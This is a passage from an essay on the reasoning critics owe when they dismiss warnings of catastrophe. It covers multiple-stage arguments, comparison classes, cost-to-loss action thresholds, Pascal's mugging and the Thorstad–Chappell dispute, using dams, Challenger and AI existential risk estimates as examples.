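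A critic might reject the conclusion as a whole and put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 0.1%. For six probabilities to multiply to 0.001 or less, at least one must be about 32% or lower, and Carlsmith's lowest is 40%. The critic must therefore doubt some step more than Carlsmith doubted any of them, and it's reasonable to ask which step that might be.

### Are long arguments unreliable, or do they only look it?

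Many critics of arguments like this one say that six uncertain steps about the next fifty years are too many to trust, without disputing any particular step. Sceptical forecasters often distrust multi-step theories for this reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks a catastrophe much more likely than 5%, argues nearly the opposite, that splitting an event into steps makes it look less probable than it is. He named this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

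Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the fallacy with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump had to get through six stages, and Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

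Arbital allows that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. It places the error in the last two stages, because a candidate who had already won the first four would probably be stronger than Silver had supposed. If we keep Silver's figures for the first four stages and use the markets' 75% for the last two combined, the original forecast triples from 1.6% to 4.7%, which still means that Trump would probably lose.

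The error can be much larger when the steps have a common cause. Suppose water flows over the top of a dam in a storm only if the main gate, the backup gate and the emergency pump all fail, and each of these fails at 7.8% of dams. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 1 in 2,100. But suppose one dam in ten is badly neglected, and each device fails there 60% of the time, compared with 2% at the others. All three then fail at about 1 dam in 46. Once the main gate has failed, the dam is probably one of the neglected ones, and the chance that the backup gate fails too is about 47%.

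Arbital gives other reasons why the totals come out too low. People overlook alternative routes to the same outcome. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so adding steps lowers the total, which tempts a sceptic who wants a low number to add more. Yudkowsky concluded that the approach was a "doomed methodology" and recommended that nobody use it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) also argues that the approach gives systematically low answers, though its author was only 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

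Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He hadn't been looking for a low number, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed, and said this was a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

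Kaufman also objected that two bad examples don't discredit a method. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step toward a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. This is a good answer to the complaint that the method proves too much because it could make almost anything look improbable. If the method does well where people have data for each step, the problem is the probabilities people supply without data.

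Carlsmith was aware of the problem and added versions of his argument with fewer premises. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum, and he would have added a percentage point or two for the other routes. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of his draft, a commenter objected that 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought far too confident. Someone filling in six moderate-looking numbers can easily miss this, because none of them looks like a confident denial. But Carlsmith answered in the same discussion that leaving a claim in one piece can also mislead, by hiding how many things must be true.

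The choice of which outcome to split into steps can matter as much as the number of steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland worried that Carlsmith's framing might bias readers towards low estimates because it lists the steps needed for a catastrophe rather than those needed for lasting safety. If safety requires six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did, people reach safety only 26% of the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many alternative routes to an event can similarly make its probability seem too high. Ten independent routes to a disaster at 5% each give a 40% chance of at least one happening, which is far too high if the author chose 5% only because 1% seemed dismissive.

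Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, so this dispute is about how well people choose the numbers. A critic who says "too many steps" has to say that every step is necessary and that some are doubtful even if the earlier ones are true. The number of steps is not enough for an objection, since anyone can divide a safe drive to work into fifty nearly certain steps. Someone who answers a low estimate with "multiple-stage fallacy" likewise has to name the common cause or alternative route that the estimate left out.

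### Distrusting an argument that one cannot fault

All of this assumes that the critic can judge the premises. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described being unable to do so in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He was convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, and then by Velikovsky's answers to them. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians, who were about as persuasive and contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't tell true arguments from false ones in this field by how good they sounded, and that he should stop changing his mind because of them.

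The odds rule supports Alexander. If he is as likely to hear a convincing argument for a false theory as for a true one, then a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his probability that the theory is true. One of his examples is a hazard claim, the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably not last much longer, given the number of people born so far. He said he had never heard a coherent refutation of it, or met anyone who fully accepted it and lived accordingly.

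How far this excuses a critic depends on how well he can spot bad arguments. Suppose a dam engineer finds no fault in 90% of the arguments he sees for true conclusions and 10% of those for false ones. If he can't fault a colleague's warning, the likelihood ratio is 9, which should raise a prior probability of 1% to about 8%. A shopkeeper in the town below, who would find both kinds of argument equally convincing, may stay at 1%. Alexander similarly limited his own helplessness to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about.

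The shopkeeper still needs a source for his 1%, such as the record of similar dams. He also can't accept an expert's elaborate argument that the dam is safe if he would have found the argument just as convincing had it been wrong.

### When a critic calls his own view obvious

Moorean rejection lets a critic keep his view without answering the argument against it, so people can use it to protect almost any belief. Marsh (2017), in *On the Socratic Injunction to Follow the Argument Where It Leads*, makes this complaint about philosophers who apply the method to religion. William Rowe, an atheist, argued that the existence of suffering counts against the existence of God. He then advised believers to respond with what he called "the G. E. Moore shift", which means concluding that one of his premises must be false because they have rational grounds for believing in God. Marsh objects that this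 makes it too easy to keep a belief in the face of evidence. If believers may do this whenever an objection is hard to answer, he sees no obvious basis for criticising people who do the same in politics or anything else.

Marsh allows some Moorean reasoning, but suggests limiting it to beliefs that are widely shared and hard to doubt. Almost everybody believes that things move and finds this nearly impossible to doubt, whereas religious beliefs are controversial and even their defenders sometimes doubt them. He also holds that if experts disagree enough about a belief, its supporters should be extremely hesitant to set aside arguments they can't answer.

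A critic who thinks it obvious that a dam will hold, or that AI will not cause a catastrophe, usually falls outside these limits, because competent people disagree with him and he can easily imagine being wrong. He can still reject the warning as a whole, but only by pointing to evidence that does not depend on the disputed argument, such as the record of similar dams. His own confidence is not enough, because Moore's comparison requires a belief that deserves more confidence than the premises, and the person who gave the warning may be just as confident.

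Some evidence is hard to share. Marsh discusses an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which all the public evidence, including DNA and eyewitnesses, indicates that you committed a murder this morning, but you clearly remember walking in the woods at the time. Plantinga thinks you may rationally keep believing you are innocent. A dam keeper who has watched the same wall for thirty years may be in a similar position when an inspector reports that it is about to give way. He may be right to trust his own judgement over the inspector's, but the people downstream don't have his experience, so he will have to show them his logbooks if he wants them to stay in their houses.

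## Starting probabilities and the choice of comparison cases

A critic who relies on the record of similar dams has to decide which dams are similar. His choice sets his prior probability of failure, so he and the engineer can agree about everything she found at the site and still reach very different estimates of the risk. The choice also affects which claims seem extraordinary, so they can both accept the sceptics' saying that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and still disagree. The critic thinks it would be extraordinary for a dam that has stood for sixty years to be about to fail, while the engineer thinks it would be extraordinary for a dam with soil washing out of it to last.

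### From Hume to Sagan

The idea is much older than the wording. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". When a witness reports something unusual, he said, our experience that witnesses usually tell the truth conflicts with our experience that such events rarely happen. The rarer the event, the weaker the testimony is as evidence. His rule for miracles was to believe the witness only if false testimony would be an even greater miracle.

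*Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming 2016) traces the idea to the present. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1812 that more extraordinary events need stronger proof, and gave the example of drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million. In the 1970s the sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof" of paranormal claims. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the present wording in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing levitation, alien visitors and the belief that razor blades stay sharp longer inside a pyramid. Sagan thought extraordinary ideas were worth pursuing, but he put the burden of proof on the people proposing them. He never said what makes a claim extraordinary. Truzzi said such a claim is unexpected, and admitted that what a person finds unexpected depends on their background.

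The odds rule makes the saying exact. A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, so it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to bring it to even odds:

1/999 × 999 = 1

Hume's rule gives the same answer. Suppose an event happens on 1 in 1,000 occasions, and a witness always reports it when it happens but also falsely reports it on 1 in 999 of the occasions when it doesn't. Over 1,000 occasions, he gives on average one true report and one false one, so a report from him is as likely to be false as true. Raising the probability to 90% would take a likelihood ratio nine times larger, or 8,991. But a hazard claim often states a probability well below one half. An engineer who says 10%, starting from 1 in 1,000, needs a ratio of only 111.

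Evidence can be extraordinary in this sense without being strange. An alarm from an ordinary pressure gauge may qualify if the gauge almost never gives false alarms. A claim can also sound extraordinary without having a low prior probability. In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, McMahon gives the example that every minute you breathe in some of the molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. A breath contains roughly 10²² molecules and the atmosphere contains roughly 10²² breaths, so once the air has mixed, each breath should contain about one molecule from Caesar's last. Anyone who knows those two figures has little reason to start with a low probability for the claim.

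Deming would call a claim extraordinary only if a great many observations contradict it and those observations come from cases that match it exactly. He says the millions of stones people have seen fall were no evidence against aeroplanes, because stones have no engines or wings. That is a good answer to a critic who calls a hazard claim extraordinary just because nothing like it has happened before. But Deming also holds that once a single condition of an experiment has changed, earlier failures no longer count against the new version. No two dams are exactly alike, so by that rule we could never learn anything about one dam from the history of another.

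The psychologist Mary Murphy writes in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (2021) that a claim is extraordinary only relative to ordinary claims, which are those that fit the prevailing theories and methods. A critic who objects that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence therefore has to say what he is comparing the hazard with.

### One dam in several classes

The set of past cases from which someone takes a starting frequency is a comparison class, or in the literature a "reference class". Every dam belongs to many of them. Suppose the records for the engineer's dam look like this, and that seepage is equally telling in all dams:

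| Comparison class | Failures within ten years | Probability after counting the seepage once |
|---|---|---|
| All dams | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Dams of its type and age | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| Dams of its type and age that show seepage | 1 in 10 | 10% |

The critic gets the 1.1% in the top row only by leaving out the dam's type and age. These raise the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so they are evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, and including them gives the engineer's 10%. Someone can also make the opposite mistake and count evidence twice, by starting from the 1 in 10 failure rate among dams that show seepage and then multiplying the odds by 11 because of the seepage, which gives 55%.

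When records are good, it hardly matters which comparison cases people start from, as long as they count everything else they know. The choice is harder when records are sparse. Suppose the critic points out that this dam stands on rock, and only six dams on record share its type, age, seepage and rock foundation. One of the six failed, a rate of 17%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. The critic must choose between this very imprecise figure and a more precise one based on dams less like this one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which is sensible, though people can still disagree about what "reliable" means.

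Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as a problem for those who define a probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rival definitions face versions of it as well. He suggested treating every probability as conditional on a description, so that "0.1% for a dam" and "1% for a dam of this type and age" do not conflict. As he conceded, this doesn't settle which figure the dam's owner should rely on.

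Treating a probability as a degree of belief does not solve the problem of choosing comparison cases. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) argues that a doctor who describes a probability as her own degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape it.

### Defending a class or mixing several

A critic can defend his comparison class by explaining how its defining features affect the outcome. A rock foundation matters because water can't wash it away as easily as soil, whereas the colour of the gatehouse has no effect. He should also choose the class before he looks up its failure rate, because with enough features to pick from, he could find a small class of dams in which none has failed. Even with no failures among six dams, the true failure rate might be almost 40%.

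The critic can also check how well his way of choosing reference classes has worked elsewhere. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for an individual case, but that making many predictions at once reduces it. An agency with 5,000 dams can see whether about a tenth of those it rated at a 10% chance of failure actually failed, while the owner of one dam has only one result to check.

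If the critic can't decide between two classes, he can report a weighted mixture. Suppose builders substantially repaired the dam in 1990, and repaired dams fail at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The critic isn't sure that the repair reached the core. He gives a weight of 60% to the repaired dams and 40% to the unrepaired ones, which fail at 1 in 100:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%

After the seepage, this becomes 4.8%. The critic thought the safer class was more likely to be the right one, but the more dangerous class supplies most of the risk, so his answer is still much closer to 10% than he may have expected. To get below 2%, he would have to give the unrepaired dams a weight of about 9% or less. The engineer can now see that they disagree about the repair, and she can look for the builders' drawings.

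### Hazards without a precedent

Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. He thought the prince reasoned correctly in asking for very strong testimony, since nothing in the prince's experience resembled frost. But he added in a note that the people of Sumatra, who have never seen water in a Russian winter, "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. Water doesn't thicken gradually as it cools, so even careful extrapolation from cool days would mislead them.

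A critic who says that no technology has ever wiped out humanity is in a similar position to the prince. He may ask for strong evidence that a new one could, but he can't be certain that it won't. The person giving the warning has a difficulty too, because no one has seen a technology wipe out humanity, whereas the prince's informants could have seen ice.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. The two Princeton computer scientists have no objection to such forecasts as an academic activity, but they object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models, because a government has to be able to explain its reasons to the people affected. They consider three ways a forecaster might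 convince a sceptic.

An inductive estimate relies on past cases. In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that no comparison class is uniquely correct and that some fit better than others. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which accident records it uses, which is accurate enough for its purposes. Choosing a comparison class is harder for political events, and they think extinction from AI is far more unusual than any of those. Other people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

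A deductive estimate relies on a theory of how the harm comes about. Combined with past observations, this works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive from the amount of computation in a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions much weaker than those about asteroids. The method also does not address loss of control.

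That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Subjective estimates differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who spent months trying to persuade one another, and a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction. It is also hard to tell from overall scores which forecasters exaggerate small risks. In one thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability, but the second never gives an estimate below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

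They go too far in concluding that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable. If a forecaster gives 1% to events that are really one in a million, we can examine those forecasts separately from the overall score. If 1% were correct, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events happened. But this check requires hundreds of similar hazards, so we can't use it for human extinction, and their main point still holds.

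The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) attributed the essay to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. This seems unfair, since the essay largely accepts that people can give probabilities to unique events. Its objection is that these particular probabilities lack justification. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She points out that everyone makes claims about the future, usually in words that different listeners interpret very differently. A policymaker who doesn't state a probability will still act on an implicit one.

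Hickman also defends forecasting by pointing to the war in Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. This does little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree that forecasting works for geopolitical events. Her comparison classes for AI are more useful. AI might resemble the arrival of search engines, the arrival of nuclear weapons, or the extinction of less intelligent species. People who choose different classes will start with very different probabilities, and each can ask the others to defend their choice.

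### Does the objection also rule out a low number?

If no comparison class, theory or reliable judgement supports a 10% chance of extinction, none supports 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly respect this. They say even the lower forecasts may be vast overestimates, but that we can't know. Their essay recommends policies that would be helpful *even if* the risk is negligible. It doesn't say the risk is negligible, although Hickman says they describe it that way.

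Elsewhere they rely on more than ignorance. They examine at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it as less persuasive and out of scope. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. One commenter asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Hickman asked how much restrictions would increase the risk.

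They answer that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, who must justify the probabilities they rely on, including against the charge that they are too high. This is a reasonable rule for proposals, but it gives a critic no reason to think that the probability is low. It also doesn't cover their own claim that restrictions would increase the risk.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the same two authors, is more explicit about its own comparison. It places AI alongside electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in control, and offers this partly as a prediction. An opponent can now object that electricity does not make plans, or ask how a comparison with earlier technologies can support a prediction about AI if the earlier essay was right that there is no comparison class. A possible reply is that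 the 2025 essay draws qualitative lessons from history, which the earlier essay allowed, and does not calculate a rate. That is fair, but qualitative lessons will not support a figure as precise as 0.01%.

A critic who is unsure which comparison class is right can average the estimates from each, weighted by his confidence in that class. Suppose he puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.01%, because earlier technologies did not cause extinction, while his opponent compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species and gets 5%. Even if his own class contributes no risk, he can give hers a weight of at most 0.2%, because 0.2% of 5% is 0.01%. He must therefore be at least 99.8% sure that her comparison is the wrong one. He might have an argument that strong, and the philosopher David Thorstad defends low priors on other grounds, but someone who thinks the choice of class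 comes down to intuition can't be that sure. The same calculation limits high estimates, since anyone who says 90% can give a weight of at most 10% to a class in which the disaster never happens.

A critic can also test a low estimate by asking what would raise it. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise his estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times his stated total.

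A critic who offers a low probability must state which comparison class he used, why it fits, and what the probability would be under his opponent's class. For the repaired dam, he can say that he used repaired dams because he thinks the work reached the core, and that the probability is 1.1% if it did and 10% if it did not. For AI, he may be unable to give a number under either class, in which case he can say only that nobody has justified a high one.

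## How high stakes change what a critic owes

A critic can show that nobody has justified a high probability of disaster without showing that a precaution would be a waste of money. Most people who insure a house against fire don't expect it to burn down. How improbable a disaster has to be before people can reasonably ignore it depends on how much harm it would do and how much it would cost to prevent.

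### Deriving the action threshold

Suppose a loss L will happen with probability p unless somebody pays C for a precaution that fully prevents it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means:

p > C/L

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of disaster exceeds C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose lowering the reservoir behind the engineer's dam would cost $10 million and a failure would cost $10 billion. The threshold is then 0.1%. If the probability of failure is 10%, as the engineer claims, the expected loss is $1 billion. A critic who proves that the probability is 1% has found a tenfold error, but the expected loss is still $100 million, ten times the cost of lowering the reservoir, so the decision doesn't change. If a failure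 would cost only $50 million, the threshold would be 20%, and the critic could accept the engineer's 10% and still oppose lowering the reservoir.

Few precautions prevent a loss completely. If lowering the reservoir removes only a fifth of the risk, the town gets a fifth of the benefit for the same money, and the threshold rises to 0.5%. The precaution may also do harm, for example by leaving farms without water, and that harm should be counted in C. The formula treats a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A town that the flood would destroy might reasonably pay more than $10 million to avoid that risk, just as homeowners pay insurers more than their expected loss.

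High stakes change what a critic can tell people to ignore, but they don't make the disaster more likely. The number of people living downstream of a dam has no effect on whether its core has cracked, so a critic who thinks the dam has a 1% chance of failing should keep saying 1% however bad the flood would be.

### Price's "big bang, low bar"

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) states the same idea as a rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks educated people often forget the rule because it has no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He proposes his title as one.

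He concludes that when one error is worse than the other, unequal burdens of proof are justified, as in criminal trials. Wrongly dismissing a warning of possible catastrophe is worse than wrongly accepting it, so whoever wants to dismiss the warning bears the heavier burden.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the boosters, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after a NASA official said he was "appalled".

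Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. Under the threshold rule, they needed to show much less, because waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and seven lives. The commission also heard very different estimates of the general risk. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100.

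Price applies the rule to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and focus on the harm AI does today. The editors called warnings of human extinction "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that such warnings help technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price answers that many leading AI scientists take the risk seriously, and that the editors can't have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss it. He takes no position on how large the risk is. He also asks why people shouldn't worry about both kinds of harm, though he accepts that time and money are limited.

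This is a good reply to the word "fearmongering", but a weaker one to the editors' point about priorities. Someone who says that the same money would do more good against present harms is making a claim about C, and can accept Price's rule. How probable a risk must be to justify a precaution also depends on the precaution. Studying a risk costs little, so a small probability is enough to justify it. Halting a technology can cost a great deal, so a risk worth taking seriously may still be too improbable to justify a halt.

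Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a rough guide to what risk might be acceptable. He thinks the acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the whole species could be no higher. No new technology has a track record long enough to establish a figure that low, although physicists have sometimes used evidence from nature to defend one.

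### Should scientists consider the cost of being wrong?

Price's argument belongs to an older debate about what the philosopher Carl Hempel called inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Most of the recent discussion starts from a 1953 article by Richard Rudner. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* sets out Rudner's argument in steps. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. To accept one, they must decide that its probability is high enough. That decision requires a value judgement, so making value judgements is also part of their job.

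Wavell quotes Rudner's two examples, the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should demand much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

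Jeffrey (1956) argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. We need to be surer of this if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals, so no single level of confidence is right for accepting the hypothesis.

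Rudner had anticipated this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 90%. This reply seems weak, because a person can be 90% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. In *Epistemic Virtues*, the philosopher John Norton also denies that Rudner's article establishes its conclusion.

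Heather Douglas, whose 2007 essay Price quotes, argues that scientists should not be excused from thinking about the consequences of their errors, because we hold everyone else responsible for such consequences when they know they could be wrong. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and someone who drives recklessly can face charges even if nobody gets hurt.

A critic of a warning can follow Jeffrey and say only "I put it at 1%, and here is why". His burden is then the same whether the dam stands above a town or an empty valley. But people usually ask a critic whether they should worry, and if he answers "no" or "it's safe", he has accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. He then needs enough evidence to bring the probability below the action threshold, which takes more evidence when the stakes are higher.

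### Pascal's mugging

If the rule lets large losses justify precautions against improbable events, someone can exploit it by inventing a larger loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this problem vivid in a 2009 article, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But suppose he puts the chance that the man can and will pay at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger can then offer him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life:

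10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days

A hundred days of happy life are worth more than a wallet, so under the threshold rule Pascal should hand his over. However low a probability Pascal states, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes close to this reasoning about AI. He says the mathematics goes against even people who give superintelligence a tiny probability, once they multiply it by the infinite value of the universe. But an infinite L makes the threshold zero, which would justify any precaution with a finite cost. It would justify both banning advanced AI, in case AI destroys humanity, and building it quickly, in case only AI could save humanity from another threat.

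Pascal might answer that the mugger's promise becomes less credible as it grows, since far fewer people could deliver a quadrillion days of life than could deliver one. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, raising the offer gains the mugger nothing. Pascal might also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off.

Ignoring tiny probabilities has a drawback, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas) illustrates with a devil who offers a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the years of happy life a person stands to gain by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹. Beckstead and Thomas call somebody who accepts every trade reckless, but somebody who stops must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because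 of a 0.1% fall in its probability. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) grants that refusing to chase tiny chances has great intuitive appeal, but argues that nobody can satisfy these intuitions in full generality.

Price calls Pascal's mugging a reasonable objection but says it isn't relevant to AI, because worried researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny, such as Carlsmith's 5%. This is enough to distinguish the two cases if the probabilities are justified, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) disputes Price's inference. A decision should depend on how much the precaution lowers the probability. A government that could cut a 5% risk to 4% is not in Pascal's position, but a donor with a one-in-a-trillion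 chance of preventing the disaster may be, even if the disaster is quite likely.

### Thorstad and Chappell on small probabilities

In late 2025 the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell publicly disagreed about what someone has to show to dismiss a small chance of enormous stakes. They were debating longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be among our main moral priorities. Much of its appeal comes from the number of people who might live if humanity avoids extinction, which some longtermists put as high as 10⁵².

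Avoiding one disaster does not secure such a future if another will soon follow. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity will survive for only four more centuries on average. Longtermists therefore often rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay low. If the risk fell by a factor of 100,000, humanity would last about 50 million years on average. Thorstad had called this hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive" in earlier work.

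In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) replied that neither description is enough. A 1% chance of extremely high stakes already makes the expected stakes high, unless the other 99% includes equally large stakes in the opposite direction. Showing that the best model implies low stakes therefore does very little to show that the expected stakes are low. The dam is a smaller example. If a critic is 99% sure of a model on which it can't fail, and gives the remaining 1% to the engineer's estimate of 10%, he is left with a 0.1% chance of failure, exactly the threshold for lowering the reservoir.

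That December, Thorstad (2025) replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He complained that longtermists defend implausible claims by giving them a modest-looking probability, such as 1%, instead of offering evidence. Anyone can play this "naming game". Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God makes belief worthwhile, and the traditional objection is that we can just as easily name a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, despite the huge stakes.

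Thorstad argues that strong claims about the distant future normally have very low probabilities, because countless such claims compete and at most a hundred incompatible ones can each have a probability of 1%. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support the largest estimates also combine several strong claims. The risk must be roughly 10–20% this century, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doubts that this combination has a probability anywhere near 1%, and sees no obvious reason to give it even 10⁻¹⁵.

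He adds that each small probability an argument relies on reduces the advantage of high stakes. If a project looks ten billion times better than its rivals, five successive assumptions with a 1% chance each cancel that advantage. Eight of them bring the probability down to 10⁻¹⁶, below the cut-off of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ that the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed for ignoring a possibility altogether.

The argument about competing claims is correct, but it doesn't determine which claims get the tiny probabilities. A broad claim can be true in many more ways than a specific one, and the time of perils is much broader than a future of compulsory carols. People also want to survive and will work to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone wants the carols. These are reasons to treat the two claims differently, though they don't establish a probability of 1%.

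Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him, saying that his numbers illustrated how expected value works and weren't meant to persuade anyone who thought the probability negligible. His original post had said that people are entitled to assign vanishingly small probabilities when they sincerely think them warranted, and he dismisses Pascal's mugger this way himself. In the same discussion, he also rejected the idea that one side's starting probabilities are justified by default until the other side argues at length. Thorstad explained that he had let readers choose their own number because the arguments in his paper didn't support a particular one.

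With that explanation, Thorstad seems to concede Chappell's main point. If the arguments don't support a particular number, they don't show that the probability is negligible, and "inconclusive" could describe a hypothesis with a 30% chance of being true. But he is right that a longtermist who relies on a probability of 1% owes a reason for choosing it over 10⁻¹⁵. A critic who says only that longtermists haven't made their case doesn't have to argue for a probability, but one who says that everybody should ignore the possibility has to argue that its probability is small enough to ignore. Thorstad's December post at least begins to do that.

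A disaster that killed everyone now alive would be enormous even if humanity had no long future to lose. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. In *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell calls anything from roughly 0.1% to 5% a reasonable estimate of the risk of a global existential catastrophe this century, while admitting that the numbers are "basically made-up". Thorstad also questions the evidence that near-term risks are high, so he could fairly ask what supports even the 0.1%. But he couldn't answer this argument by attacking the time of perils hypothesis, because the eight million expected deaths don't depend on that hypothesis.

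### How laws assign the burden

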